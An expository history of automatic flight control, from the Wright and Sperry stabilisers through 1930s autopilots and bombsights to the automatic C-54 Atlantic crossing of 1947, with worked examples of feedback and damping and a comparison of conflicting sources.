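# Automatic flight control from the first autopilots to the fly-by-wire airliner, and what it did to the pilot's job

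## How an aeroplane is controlled and what automation can take over

Automatic flight control uses machinery to do some of the work of flying an aircraft. It began in the 1910s with the autopilot, which controls an aircraft's attitude (whether its nose is up or down and its wings level or tilted), heading, height or path without continuous input from a pilot. Engineers later extended automation to navigation, landing in fog and running the engines. In 1988 the Airbus A320 became the first airliner in service with digital fly-by-wire, in which a computer turns the pilot's control inputs into movements of surfaces on the wings and tail. Airliners in 2026 still carry two pilots, whereas a long-distance crew in the 1940s could number five.

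These systems took over different parts of the pilot's work, decades apart. The differences are easiest to see from the cockpit of an aeroplane with no automation.

### Three axes and the surfaces that turn an aircraft

An aeroplane can rotate in three ways. It rolls about a line from nose to tail when one wing drops and the other rises. It pitches about a line from wingtip to wingtip when the nose goes up or down, and it yaws about a vertical line when the nose swings left or right. The pilot manages these rotations with control surfaces, hinged parts that change the flow of air over the wings and tail. *Flight Controls*, a training chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pairs the ailerons with roll, the elevator with pitch and the rudder with yaw.

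The ailerons sit on the rear edges of the wings, towards the tips, and move in opposite directions. When the pilot turns the control wheel to the right, the right aileron goes up and reduces the lift on that wing, while the left aileron goes down and adds lift. The aeroplane then rolls right. The elevator is on the tail. Pulling the control column back raises the elevator's rear edge, which forces the tail down and brings the nose up. Pedals move the rudder, which is on the upright fin, and pressing the left pedal swings the nose left.

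The three controls interact. The lowered aileron adds drag as well as lift, so a roll to the right tends to pull the nose to the left, and the pilot has to correct with the rudder. A banked wing needs more lift to hold its height, so the pilot keeps some back pressure on the column throughout the turn. The controls feel soft at low speed and firm at high speed, and the same movement has a different effect on the approach than in the cruise. Pilots also use trim, usually a small tab or an adjustable tailplane, to hold the nose where they want it without constantly pushing or pulling.

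On early aircraft, rods and cables carried the pilot's movements to the control surfaces, as they still do on small aircraft. As aeroplanes grew larger and faster, the air pressed harder on the surfaces, and designers added hydraulic power to help move them.

### The feedback loop

A pilot keeping the wings level by hand notices a tilt, corrects it, and checks the result. An autopilot does the same with a feedback loop, repeatedly measuring the difference between the wanted and the actual state and moving a control to reduce it. The Aircraft Electronics Association, a trade body, illustrates this with a thermostat, which senses the warmth a furnace produces and regulates the furnace in response. In an aircraft, a gyroscope does the sensing. Its spinning mass keeps its direction while the aeroplane tilts around it, which gives the system a fixed reference. A controller then sends a signal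 proportional to the error to a servo, a motor that moves the control surface.

Suppose a gust drops the left wing of a light aeroplane by 5 degrees, and the autopilot applies one degree of aileron for each degree of bank. It first applies 5 degrees of aileron to lift the left wing, then reduces this as the wing rises, reaching neutral when the wings are level. But the aeroplane is still rolling at that point, because the autopilot has done nothing to stop the roll. Assume, plausibly, that each degree of aileron speeds up the roll by 4 degrees per second every second, and that air resistance alone would cut the roll rate to about a third of its value in one second. The aeroplane then passes through level after about a second, still rolling at 6 degrees per second, and reaches 2.2 degrees of bank on the other side. The autopilot corrects that error too, overshoots again by about 1 degree,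 and the wings keep rocking until the motion dies away.

The remedy is damping, which means making the aileron respond to how fast the bank is changing as well as to how large it is:

aileron angle = 1 × bank angle + 0.5 × rate of change of bank angle

As the wing rises, the bank decreases, so its rate of change is negative and the second term starts reducing the aileron deflection early. With 1.8 degrees of bank left and the wing rising at 3.6 degrees per second, the two terms cancel. The aileron then deflects the other way and slows the roll. This reduces the overshoot from 2.2 degrees to about 0.14.

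Under a U.S. Department of Defense specification, a pilot tests the autopilot by overpowering it, banking the aircraft to about 20 degrees and letting go. The autopilot must then bring the aircraft back with no more than one overshoot, of at most 20 per cent of the original deviation. The undamped loop in the example overshoots by 44 per cent and would fail, while the damped one overshoots by 3 per cent.

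Autopilots differ in how they combine the two terms. Aircraft Systems Tech's *Autopilot Systems* (2017) distinguishes position-based systems, which correct any departure from a stored attitude, from rate-based systems, which counter the speed of the movement. It reports that most large aircraft use rate-based systems. Too much damping makes the aircraft return slowly. A degree of aileron has more effect at high speed than at low speed, so settings that suit the cruise can be too weak for the approach.

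### Five jobs for automation

The loop in the example, called the inner loop, only steadies the aircraft. The earliest autopilots provided this loop, but an aeroplane with its wings level can still drift off course in a crosswind or fly into a hill.

An outer loop follows a route by setting targets for the inner loop. The FAA's *Automated Flight Control* describes a pilot selecting a heading of 270 degrees, due west. The system reads the present heading and bank, works out which way to turn and how far, and chooses a suitable bank angle, usually no more than 30 degrees. The inner loop then holds that bank just as it held zero in the earlier example. As the aircraft approaches the new heading, the outer loop reduces the target bank until the wings are level on that heading.

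Outer loops run more slowly than inner ones. *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (Boy, 2020) describes the pilot Etienne Tarnowski's scheme for sorting automation by each loop's response time: about half a second for basic control, 15 seconds for guidance, a minute for navigation, and ten minutes for air traffic management. Boy places the guidance loop in the early 1980s and the navigation loop in the mid-1980s. Those dates fit the integrated digital systems of the time, but simpler autopilots were already following radio beams in the 1940s.

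An outer loop follows its target even when the target is a poor one. According to the FAA chapter, an autopilot in heading mode does not follow the route in the navigation computer and will hold its heading until the fuel runs out. If the pilot selects a steeper climb than the engines can sustain, the autopilot will fly the aircraft into a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift.

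Landing requires the same kind of steering with far less room for error. The instrument landing system (ILS) uses radio beams from the runway to show an aircraft its sideways and vertical error on the approach, and an outer loop can correct those errors as it would a wrong heading. Just before the wheels touch, the aircraft must also flare, raising its nose to slow the descent, and the engines must come back to low power at the right moment. Autoland flies the approach, flare and touchdown while the crew supervises. Because a pilot has little time to catch a fault so close to the ground, autoland has redundant channels, two or three doing the same job in parallel, so that the system can detect a faulty one and cut it out.

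Automation can take over cockpit work other than steering too. An autothrottle sets engine power. A flight management system, the computer that stores the route and performance data and gives the autopilot its targets, can also plan fuel use. Other equipment monitors the engines, the electrical supply and the hydraulics, which was once the job of a flight engineer in a crew of up to five.

The remaining job for automation is to interpret the pilot's own commands, as fly-by-wire does. The pilot moves a stick or wheel, the movement becomes an electrical signal, and a computer works out how far to move each control surface.

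### Why fly-by-wire is not an autopilot

On an aeroplane with ordinary controls, the autopilot is an addition whose servos move the same control surfaces that the pilot moves. When the pilot switches it off, the column and pedals work as they did before. The US rule for airliners, *Flight guidance system* in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), requires that each pilot have a quick way to disengage the autopilot on the control wheel or its equivalent. Pilots can also physically overpower an autopilot.

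If a pilot pushes or pulls on the column while the autopilot is holding a height, the autopilot may trim against the pressure, sometimes until the trim reaches the limit of its travel. When the autopilot disconnects, the controls work as before, but the aircraft may be badly out of trim. The FAA attributes a number of crashes to pilots who tried to "help" the autopilot in this way. The FAA (2022) also lists hazardous out-of-trim conditions among the autopilot problems that accident investigators and a human-factors team reported to it.

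When the crew of a fly-by-wire airliner switch off the autopilot, the flight-control computers keep working, and the pilot flies through them. A control law is the rule by which the computer turns the pilot's input into a response from the aircraft. On many such aircraft, pushing the stick sideways sets a wanted rate of roll, and the computer applies as much aileron as it takes to get that rate. This is the same feedback loop, with the pilot supplying the wanted state. A control law may also include limits that the pilot cannot exceed, as on the A320. The resistance a pilot feels in fly-by-wire controls is artificial, because no cable connects them to the control surfaces.

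An autopilot is either on or off, but the automation in a fly-by-wire aircraft is always on in normal operation. Even a pilot flying by hand is giving instructions to a computer.

### The airman and the chauffeur

Designers disagreed about how much of the flying to leave to the pilot long before they had electronics. The historian Charles Gibbs-Smith sorted the pioneers into two camps, and Invention & Technology's *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* describes their dispute. The "chauffeurs" thought of an aeroplane as a winged car that should keep itself steady while the person aboard merely steered. Many Europeans took this view, from George Cayley in the early nineteenth century to Frederick Lanchester in the 1890s. They experimented almost entirely with pilotless models, which crash unless they are stable. The "airmen", above all Otto Lilienthal in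 Germany and the Wright brothers in the United States, wanted a machine that the pilot could control closely, and they learned by riding gliders.

Stability here means that an aircraft, once disturbed, returns to its former condition without any action by the pilot. The same system can be stable about one reference state and unstable about another (Ohio State University course notes, 2021). A pendulum, for example, is stable hanging down but unstable balanced on end. The more strongly an aeroplane resists disturbance, the more it also resists the pilot's control inputs.

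The Wrights' aeroplane of 1903 was unstable in pitch and sideways. The sideways instability seems to have been largely deliberate, since the brothers knew from bicycles that a rider can balance an unstable machine. The instability in pitch was apparently an accident. Many successful aircraft of the First World War were unstable too, including the Curtiss Jenny, on which thousands of Americans learned to fly. In 1921, after two years of flight tests, the engineer Frederick Norton and the test pilot Eddie Allen of a US government laboratory reported that pilots generally could not tell a stable machine from an unstable one.

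By 1935 hardly anyone in the profession would have argued for an unstable aeroplane. Flights had become longer and landings faster, pilots were flying in cloud by instruments, and they had to take their hands off the controls to work the radio. The Lockheed designer Kelly Johnson wrote that year that an unstable aeroplane was flyable but tiring, and that in cloud it was a comfort to know the aircraft would keep its course if the pilot let go. Engineers settled on moderate stability, with less for fighters than for transports.

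A designer can make an aircraft steady through its shape or through machinery. An autopilot can hold the wings level whether or not the airframe would level itself. Designers made later fighters unstable on purpose so that they would respond quickly, and computers move the control surfaces continually so that the aircraft feels stable to the pilot. These unstable airframes belong to the airman's tradition, but the pilot's experience of flying them is closer to the chauffeur's.

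### The main events, by date

- 1914: Lawrence Sperry demonstrates a gyroscopic autopilot in France and wins 50,000 francs in an aeroplane-safety competition, as Invention & Technology's *Flying Blind* recounts.
- September 1947: A US military transport flies from Newfoundland to England, take-off and landing included, with nobody touching the controls.
- By 1975: British engineers have brought automatic landing in fog from trials into passenger service on the Trident airliner.
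- 1950s to 1980s: Airlines remove the radio operator, the navigator and then the flight engineer from the cockpit.
- 1988: The Airbus A320 enters service. In June one crashes during a display flight at Habsheim in eastern France.
- 1992: An A320 hits high ground on its approach to Strasbourg.
- 2009: Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashes into the Atlantic.
- 2026: Airliners still fly with two pilots.

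## The Sperry gyroscopic autopilot, 1912 to 1945

Orville Wright and Lawrence Sperry publicly demonstrated the first two devices to steady an aeroplane by feedback, Wright near Dayton, Ohio, on 31 December 1913 and Sperry outside Paris on 18 June 1914. Both devices moved the control surfaces without the pilot, but they sensed tilt in different ways. Later autopilots used gyroscopes, as Sperry's did.

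### Orville Wright's pendulum and vane

The Wrights had been working on automatic control since 1905, according to Wright State University Libraries' *Wright Model E Flyer & the Collier Trophy* (2013). Their patent *Flying-machine*, filed in 1908, describes two sensors. The pitch sensor was a small horizontal vane set at an angle to the wings. If the air met the wings at a steeper angle than the set angle, it struck the vane from below and lifted it, which opened a valve. Compressed air then drove a piston that moved the elevator and lowered the nose. If the nose went too low, the air struck the vane from above and the process reversed. The pilot could change the vane's angle with a handle to climb or descend with the device still working.

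The Wrights used a weighted pendulum to control roll. When the aeroplane tilted, the pendulum swung relative to the frame and opened a second valve, which drove a piston that twisted the wings (the Wrights' alternative to ailerons) and turned the rudder. The brothers expected the first swing to carry the controls past neutral, and the pendulum to swing back and forth before coming to rest.

A worse defect of the pendulum in an aircraft is that it gives the same reading in a properly banked turn as in level flight. The turn presses everything aboard towards the cockpit floor, so a hanging weight points at the floor even when the wings are steeply tilted. This suited a pilot who wanted to turn, because he set the rudder and the pendulum settled the wings at the right bank. But if the aeroplane drifted into a banked turn by itself, the pendulum registered no error and the device did not correct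 the turn.

In December 1913 Wright told the Aero Club of America that his stabiliser was more accurate and reliable than any aviator, according to a telegraphed report in New Zealand's Stratford Evening Post, *Aviation* (1913). On New Year's Eve he made 17 demonstration flights, and on the last he flew seven consecutive turns with his hands off the controls. The chronology in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wilbur and Orville Wright* lists the three witnesses as a dentist, an optometrist and the engineer Grover Loening, who then worked for the Wright Company. The flights won Wright the Collier Trophy, an annual American prize for aeronautics. The device he flew differed slightly from the one in the patent, according to the subtitle of Scientific American's *The Wright Automatic Stabilizer for Aeroplanes* (1914).

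### How the Sperry stabiliser worked

Lawrence Sperry's father Elmer had founded a company in Brooklyn in 1910 to make gyroscopic compasses and stabilisers for ships. Torpedoes had used gyroscopes to hold a straight course since the 1890s, but an aeroplane needed control in both pitch and roll. Elmer Sperry set out a complete system in *Aeroplane-stabilizer*, a 1914 patent application.

The autopilot's level reference was a ring carrying four electrically driven gyroscopes in two pairs. The ring hung on pivots, so it could stay level while the aeroplane tilted. Sperry placed the pivots above the ring's centre of gravity, so gravity also tended to keep it level. A long disturbance such as a spiral descent could still push the gyroscopes out of position, and a small motor then pushed them back.

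A sensor called the pick-off then measured the deviation. Sperry used an electrical contact strip fixed to the ring and a contact arm mounted on the aeroplane's frame. When the aeroplane tilted, the arm slid along the strip and closed one of two circuits.

The servo drew its force from a small windmill in the airflow, which kept a shaft turning. Each circuit worked a magnetic clutch that connected the shaft to the control cables. One clutch pulled the cables one way and the other pulled them the opposite way, so the gyroscopes had only to move a light contact. William Scheck's biography of Lawrence on HistoryNet describes a version in which compressed-air pistons supplied the force instead.

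The last part was the follow-up, a cord running back from the control mechanism to the contact arm. In the earlier example, the left wing is 5 degrees low and the autopilot applies one degree of aileron for each degree of bank. The contact closes, the clutch engages and the ailerons begin to move, while the cord draws the contact arm back towards neutral. When the ailerons reach 5 degrees, the arm is at neutral, the circuit opens and the ailerons stop. Once the wing has risen to 4 degrees of bank, the ailerons are one degree too far over, so the arm touches the other contact and the opposite clutch takes that degree off. By the time the wings are level, the ailerons are neutral. Without the follow-up, the first clutch would have kept pulling until the ailerons hit their stops and held them there until the wings came level, and the aeroplane would have rolled hard the other way.

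This is the undamped loop of the earlier example, and the Sperrys knew it tended to overshoot. In a patent of May 1916, Lawrence Sperry added a spring to prevent "hunting", the engineers' word for repeated overshooting. His father's patent included a small hinged plane that reacted to a vertical gust and started the correction before the aeroplane had pitched.

The Sperrys also gave the device some authority over the pilot. A spring-loaded fan measured airspeed. If the speed fell below a critical value, the fan closed a circuit that put the aeroplane into a glide and disconnected the lever the pilot used to adjust the stabiliser, until the speed recovered. Seven decades later, the limits built into the A320's control laws applied the same idea much more widely.

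Lawrence's version let the pilot fly directly by hand, fly by hand with the servo's help, fly automatically under gyroscopic control, or adjust the automatic control by lever. In automatic flight, the cockpit levers moved with the control surfaces, which Lawrence thought would help train pilots.

### The flight at Bezons

The French competition was for safety devices, and Sperry flew last of the 57 aircraft on the programme. He flew a Curtiss flying boat along the Seine with a French mechanic, Emile Cachin. *Aircrew and Automation* (1985), a presidential address to the Royal Institute of Navigation, describes Sperry standing up with both hands in the air while Cachin walked out on the wing. Spectators could see the ailerons move to balance the mechanic's weight. Sperry also demonstrated the automatic glide, in which the aircraft dived to regain speed as it neared a stall. On the final pass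 both men were out on the wings, leaving the pilot's seat empty.

According to Invention & Technology, the wings stayed "nearly level" with Cachin on one of them, which is about as level as the mechanism could hold them. The follow-up kept the ailerons deflected only while some tilt remained. Balancing a man on the wing required the ailerons to stay deflected, so the aeroplane had to fly with that wing slightly low unless the pilot adjusted the lever.

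HistoryNet also reports that the device controlled the aircraft unassisted during takeoff and landing with a French officer, Commandant Barrès, aboard. This was probably not an automatic landing in the modern sense, because the stabiliser's sensors measured tilt, airspeed and gusts but not height. At most, it could have held a steady glide down to the water while somebody worked the engine.

The aviation writer William Cathcart declared that the human factor could "now be entirely eliminated". A few days later, a *New York Times* editorial doubted that any aeroplane would ever be as stable as an airship.

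### Why armies and airlines held back

The French tested the stabiliser during the First World War and found it too heavy, at 40 pounds (18 kilograms). It also interfered with the sudden manoeuvres that could save a pilot in combat, which was the airmen's old argument against the chauffeurs.

Fitting the stabiliser was also awkward because manufacturers had not yet agreed on how a pilot should work the controls. On Curtiss machines the pilot moved the ailerons by leaning in a shoulder yoke, other makers linked them to the armrests of the seat, and some aircraft had a car's steering wheel for the rudder. A stabiliser built for one layout did not suit another. Fitting became easier as makers settled on a central stick and foot controls.

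Pilots did not trust the autopilot. The US Navy, which paid for Sperry's research, assigned Lieutenant Patrick Bellinger to fly with him, and Bellinger tended to grab the controls whenever the device seemed slow. On one flight he forced himself to wait, but he waited too long and the aircraft flew into the water off San Diego. According to HistoryNet, this convinced him to trust the device, and he later sat in the cockpit while Sperry climbed out on the wing.

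According to HistoryNet, Lawrence returned from Britain in 1916 with a briefcase full of orders for the stabilizer. Popular Mechanics' *Aeroplane stabilizer* (1916) claimed that the device made an aeroplane as unlikely to overturn as a motor car. The Sperrys also worked on a flying bomb, which had no pilot to doubt the device and no need to manoeuvre in combat. For piloted aircraft, they concentrated on instruments that showed the pilot what the aircraft was doing and left the controls to him, such as the 1917 turn indicator, a gyroscope attached to a needle. Airlines had hardly begun to exist, and Lawrence died in December 1923 when his aeroplane came down in the English Channel.

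Pilots also resisted the instruments. In the 1920s a pilot who lost sight of the ground in cloud usually fell into a spiral dive, and nobody knew why until experiments with one pilot under a canvas hood revealed the cause. The human sense of balance has the same defect as Wright's pendulum, so a pilot in a gently developing banked turn feels upright. He notices the speed building up, pulls back to stop what seems to be a straight dive, and tightens the turn. Some fliers hung a watch on its chain in the cockpit as a guide, but in a banked turn it pointed at the floor, just as the pendulum did. The turn indicator showed the turn correctly, but pilots who could not feel the turn often complained that the instrument worked well in clear air and failed in cloud.

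Charles Lindbergh, then a mail pilot, bailed out twice in bad weather in 1926 before he learned to trust the needle over his own senses. In 1929 Jimmy Doolittle made a complete flight under a hood, using better gyroscopic instruments that Elmer Sperry Jr., Lawrence's brother, had developed for him. From 1932 the US Commerce Department's pilot ratings required skill in instrument flying and radio navigation.

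### The autopilot as relief pilot

These new duties created a demand for autopilots that the 1914 flight had not. Pilots now had to steer by dials, read maps, follow radio signals and talk to the ground, sometimes for hours. A device that held the aeroplane steady while they did this was worth the added weight, and Elmer Sperry Jr. led the work on one.

In 1929, after nearly 60 hours of trials, Sperry's stabiliser flew a Ford trimotor from Ohio to Washington and on to Long Island through wind and fog. The pilot hardly touched the controls between take-off and landing. The device now held direction as well as pitch and roll, and Time described it as having two gyroscopes instead of the earlier four. The magazine compared it favourably with "a sleepy pilot", and the War Department announced that the automatic pilot had arrived.

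Fatigue was the main argument for the first airline installation too. In the early 1930s Eastern Air Transport put a Sperry autopilot in a Curtiss Condor, and a newspaper found out before the company had asked the regulator for permission. To calm concerns, the airline took 18 journalists and other guests on a flight, where they saw the pilot sitting with his legs crossed and his hands behind his head. *Time* reported that a fresh pilot makes about 50 corrections a minute and a tired one about 20, while the machine does not tire. It also claimed that the autopilot removed the risk of blind flying. The autopilot did remove the risk of a spiral dive, but a pilot flying blind could still hit a hill.

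The pilot of the Condor still handled take-off and landing. Once on course, he set the compass direction, engaged a clutch and turned to his weather maps and radio reports. US Army captain George Holloman made an experimental automatic landing in 1937, as historian Timothy Schultz recounts in War Room's *The Man in the Machine*. According to Air University Press's review, *The Problem with Pilots*, Schultz's book on the period treats the pilot as the weakest link in flight.

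Drift remained a problem. Friction in a gyroscope's pivots slowly turns it away from its original direction, and even after the Second World War the error could exceed 10 degrees an hour. After an hour, an autopilot relying on such a gyroscope would hold the aircraft in a 10-degree bank. Sperry's A-2 autopilot corrected the drift with pendulums. The gyroscope was accurate over short periods, so the A-2 used it for quick corrections. The pendulums gave false readings during turns but were accurate on average over a long flight, so the A-2 used them to keep bringing the gyroscope back upright. The pilot still had to reset the heading gyroscope from time to time, because pendulums cannot detect compass direction.

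Wiley Post saw a prototype of the Sperry autopilot at the factory in 1933 and insisted on having it for his attempt to fly round the world alone. Two years earlier he had made the trip in 8 days and 16 hours with a navigator, Harold Gatty. The solo flight with the autopilot took 7 days and 19 hours. The device gave him trouble, but it held the aircraft steady while he navigated. On the last leg he fell asleep over the Canadian Rockies, and the autopilot kept the aeroplane straight and level.

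Airlines began using the autopilot regularly in 1934, on the Boeing 247 and the Douglas DC-2. According to Invention & Technology, it could not keep an airliner on course for hours, and pilots used it for breaks of ten or fifteen minutes.

### Steering through the bombsight

Bombing gave air forces a need for steady flight that fighter combat had not. Without air resistance, a bomb released from 6,000 metres would fall for about 35 seconds, keeping the sideways motion the aircraft had at release. If a bomber flying at 110 metres per second is one degree off its proper track, the bomb drifts sideways at nearly 2 metres per second and lands almost 70 metres from where it should.

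The Sperry A-3 autopilot on early B-17 bombers had servos that reacted slowly and tended to overcorrect, especially in rough air. Electronic autopilots did better because their amplifiers could combine several signals, which gave the Sperry A-5 the damping that the 1914 device had lacked.

On the bombing run, the bombsight formed an outer control loop around the autopilot. The bombardier kept the target in the telescope, the sight calculated the course and the moment of release, and his adjustments steered the aircraft through the autopilot. The pilot still managed the engines, because there was no autothrottle.

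Using the Norden bombsight with the Minneapolis-Honeywell C-1 autopilot allowed two people to fly the same aeroplane. In *The socio-technical construction of precision bombing*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, O'Mara (2011) found that this equipment set off conflict among American crews about who controlled the bomber as a whole, because it gave crew members varying control over the flying. The Army settled the matter by giving command to the pilot, regardless of who was steering.

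## The automatic Atlantic flight of September 1947

On the evening of 21 September 1947 a Douglas C-54, a four-engined American military transport, took off from Stephenville in Newfoundland. It landed the next morning at Brize Norton, a Royal Air Force station in Oxfordshire, and officials in Washington announced that no one had touched the controls during the flight. The C-54's equipment steered it across the ocean and also worked the throttles, flaps and wheels, whereas the wartime bombsight had steered an aircraft through its autopilot only for the few minutes of a bombing run.

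The project began in the all-weather section of the US Army Air Forces, which became the independent US Air Force three days before the flight. In February 1946, New Zealand's Evening Star reported in *Automatic Flight* that the section had taken four months to develop equipment that could take off, fly a chosen course and land, and had already installed a set in a transport. The crew only monitored the equipment, although the designers did not intend the aircraft to fly without a crew. The section's chief, Colonel Ben Kelsey, expected that people would soon be able to push a button marked with a destination and just watch the equipment until they arrived.

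### From the button to the runway

In March 1948, Captain John Herbert described the finished system in the Air Force magazine *Flying Safety*, and This Day in Aviation's *1 September 1947* reprints his account. The Automatic Flight Controller, which newspapers called a "mechanical brain", sat in the main cabin. It read the flight and engine instruments, tuned the radios and carried out a stored sequence of steps. Most steps began when a measurement reached a set value.

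| Stage or trigger | Action by the controller |
|---|---|
| Pilot lines up on the runway and presses the destination button | Starts the take-off |
| Height reaches 50 feet | Raises the wheels |
| Height reaches 1,000 feet | Raises the flaps |
| Climb | Adjusts engine power until the aircraft reaches cruising height |
| Cruise | Holds a preset magnetic heading while a counter adds up the miles |
| Counter reaches the preset mileage | Turns to the next heading or, after the last one, steers towards a chosen radio station |
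| Aircraft reaches the station | Closes the throttles, sets the propellers and fuel mixture for landing, lowers the wheels and flaps, and circles down at 500 feet per minute |
| Height falls to 2,000 feet | Joins the radio glide path and follows it to the runway |

The US embassy in London added that the equipment cut the engines after landing. The Greymouth Evening Star, a New Zealand newspaper in the Papers Past archive, printed the embassy's account on 26 September.

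Gyroscopic stabilisation and steering an autopilot by radio beam were both ordinary by 1947. The new feature was a controller that changed the autopilot's settings at each stage of the flight, which airline pilots of the 1930s had done themselves. But the crew had to set every step before take-off, and Herbert's account includes no step for an engine failure or a wheel that failed to lower.

Captain Thomas Wells, the project's test pilot and the copilot on the crossing, admitted to Herbert that some touchdowns could easily have counted as hard landings. He said the team had chosen the C-54 for this reason: "That gear can really take it." The cause may have been the lack of a flare, since Herbert describes the aircraft flying down the glide path and landing without mentioning one. On a typical glide path of 3 degrees, an aircraft flying at 120 mph (176 feet per second) sinks at about 9 feet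 per second. A good flare cuts that to 2 or 3. Current US rules require an airliner's landing gear to withstand 10 feet per second, so a C-54 that followed the beam straight into the ground would have come close to the modern limit on each landing.

Wells compared the state of the art to Ford's first mass-produced car, telling Herbert, "We are strictly in the Model 'T' stage of development."

### Holding a course across an ocean

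On 1 September, three weeks before the crossing, Wells made a trip over the United States in the same C-54. It flew about 2,900 miles, from Wilmington, Ohio, to Presque Isle, Maine, then to Jacksonville, Florida, and back to Wilmington. It passed over Presque Isle and Jacksonville without landing because the crew had set the landing sequence only for Wilmington. The Atlantic route was shorter, but any radio station along it would have to be on a ship.

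One of the Royal Air Force observers on the crossing probably wrote the best short account of its navigation. The crew list names a Group Captain H. E. "Boster", and *Navigation in Automatic Flight* (Boxer, 1948), which described the flight in the Royal Institute of Navigation's journal a few months later, gives its author's initials as H. E. C. The article lists three magnetic heading selectors, two air mileage units (which measure distance flown through the air) and a radio compass. The radio compass, which shows the direction of a transmitter, could switch by itself between preselected frequencies.

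More than one heading was useful because the shortest route over a globe changes direction along the way. From Stephenville to Brize Norton it starts at about 63 degrees, roughly east-north-east, and ends at about 108 degrees, a little south of east. In still air, an aircraft could follow that curve fairly closely with three headings.

The air over the Atlantic is seldom still. Herbert gives the distance as 2,400 miles and the time as 12 hours 5 minutes, an average of 199 mph. Suppose a steady 20 mph wind blew from the north and the aircraft simply held its headings. The wind would carry it sideways for the whole flight:

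20 mph × 12.08 hours = 242 miles

The C-54 would then have arrived near Rennes in Brittany instead of in Oxfordshire. The crew could correct for a known wind by setting the heading about 6 degrees into it, but they had to choose that setting before take-off, using a forecast for half a day over the ocean.

A tailwind causes a different error, because an air mileage unit measures distance through the air rather than over the ground. The planners allowed 15 hours for the return trip in October, or 160 mph. The outward and return speeds fit an aircraft flying at about 180 mph through the air, with a 20 mph west wind helping it eastwards and slowing it westwards. If the crew had set the counter to 2,400 air miles on the outward flight and ignored such a wind, the aircraft would have flown about 270 miles too far and been over the Low Countries when the count ended.

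Radio homing removes both errors. The controller keeps turning the aircraft toward the station, so an aircraft that starts within range gets there whatever the wind. An undated magazine item, *Radio Control Flies Plane Straight to Port without Drift*, explains that a crosswind still pushes an aircraft homing on one station off the direct line. With a 20 mph crosswind and a start 100 miles out, the C-54 would have strayed at most about 4 miles from that line before curving back to the station. On a fixed heading, it would have missed the station by 10 miles. The device described in the item kept the aircraft on a straight track by using two stations in line with each other.

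Accounts differ on how much of the crossing relied on homing. According to the embassy, the aircraft picked up a beam from a ship soon after it reached its cruising height and homed on it until a second ship, in mid-Atlantic, took over. A transmitter on a lorry at Brize Norton then guided it in. Herbert does not mention ships. In his version, the counters and heading selectors controlled the flight until the aircraft had covered the preset distance, and it homed on a station only after that. Boxer's equipment list fits a mixture of the two, in which the aircraft held a heading until it came within range of the next transmitter and the radio compass then switched frequency.

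A report on the return flight supports the embassy's account of the ships. The Chronicle (Levin)'s *Pilotless Return Flight Across Atlantic* (1947) described the C-54 leaving Lyneham, another English airfield, on 7 October for Stephenville. This time the planners intended to do without beams from ships, which suggests that the outward flight had used them. The crew set the equipment to pick up a land station 100 miles from Stephenville.

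The October plan was the harder test of navigation. The aircraft had to fly 2,300 miles on preset headings, more than 14 hours at 160 mph, and arrive within 100 miles of the station. An average error of 7 mph in the forecast crosswind would have put it outside that range. The newspaper published its report on the day of departure, before anyone could know the outcome.

### Twelve hours or ten

Herbert and Boxer both give 12 hours 5 minutes for the September flight. Press reports gave shorter times. The Greymouth Evening Star had 10 hours 15 minutes, the Bay of Plenty Times' *Pilotless Plane Flies Atlantic* (1947) had just over 10 hours, and Time said about ten. Herbert and Boxer also agree on the take-off time, since Boxer's 22.15 Greenwich Mean Time is Herbert's 17.15 in Eastern Standard Time.

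A C-54 with a good tailwind could have covered the 2,400 miles in 10 hours 15 minutes, which needs an average of 234 mph. The longer time is still better supported, since it comes from the service that flew the aircraft and from a navigation journal whose contributor was probably aboard, but these two sources may rely on the same official record, so they are not necessarily independent. If they are right, the aircraft landed at 10.20 Greenwich Mean Time, and a reporter may have mistaken the hour of arrival for the length of the flight, though this is only a guess.

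The counts of people aboard are easier to reconcile. The Bay of Plenty Times gave 13, Time gave 14, and New Zealand's Press, in *Aircraft Flies Atlantic Without a Pilot* (1947), mentioned an emergency crew of nine. This Day in Aviation lists nine crew and five observers by name, for a total of 14. The reported distance also varies, from Herbert's 2,400 miles to 2,490 in another caption from the same paper, *Mechanical Brain* (1947). The shortest route measures 2,475 miles.

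The Greymouth paper wrongly called the crossing the longest pilotless flight ever made and gave the previous record as 2,000 miles, set in June. The trip of 1 September had been about 400 miles longer than the crossing.

The evidence that the flight was automatic is weakest for the take-off. Boxer writes that the aircraft took off automatically, and Herbert's sequence begins on the runway. But the commentary of the British Paramount News newsreel *Robot Plane Flies Ocean* claimed only that the pilots never touched the controls after the take-off. The newsreel's files also contain a garbled transcript of an interview on 24 September, in which the British air minister, Philip Noel-Baker, asked how much the pilots had done. The aircraft's commander, Colonel James Gillespie, seems to answer that he had done one take-off and Wells the other, though he may have meant lining up and pressing the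 button. Boxer's statement is more explicit. A demonstration for the cameras that day would have shown little about the take-off either way, because according to British Paramount News' *Cameraman's Caption Sheet*, the aircraft flew past the landing truck without landing.

### The work that people still did

Someone worked out the headings and mileages, chose the radio frequencies and set them all in the controller before pilots taxied the C-54 to the runway and pointed it in the right direction. Ships had to be on station with their transmitters running. The British set up the landing system at Brize Norton. James Anast, the project's engineer, told the newsreel that it was similar to the ones in the United States.

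A C-54 normally flew with a crew of five, but the automatic one carried nine, including two navigators, a flight engineer and a radio operator. Gillespie told reporters that they "could have slept in comfort" but were too interested in watching the equipment. Their attention was also a safeguard. Herbert describes only one controller, whereas later automatic landing systems had redundant channels, so the C-54's crew had to detect any fault and take over themselves.

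The test also avoided most of what makes an airline flight difficult. Time called the weather at Brize Norton unusually fine. The newsreel nevertheless claimed that the equipment would bring an airliner safely on to the runway in total fog, which a landing in clear air could not show. Anast only hoped that electronics would take over the last stages of a landing when bad weather made them impossible for a human pilot.

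Storms were a danger in the cruise as well. That summer pilots from the same Air Force centre in Ohio, the All-Weather Flying Center, flew P-61 fighters into 78 thunderstorms about 1,300 times to study them. Robert Hotz reported the results in Aviation Week that October. One pilot met only mild turbulence on a pass through a storm at 10,000 feet, but on the eighth pass at the same height an updraught hit the aircraft so violently that he thought he had collided with another plane, and he lost control. The controller in the C-54 could not detect a storm ahead or choose a way round it.

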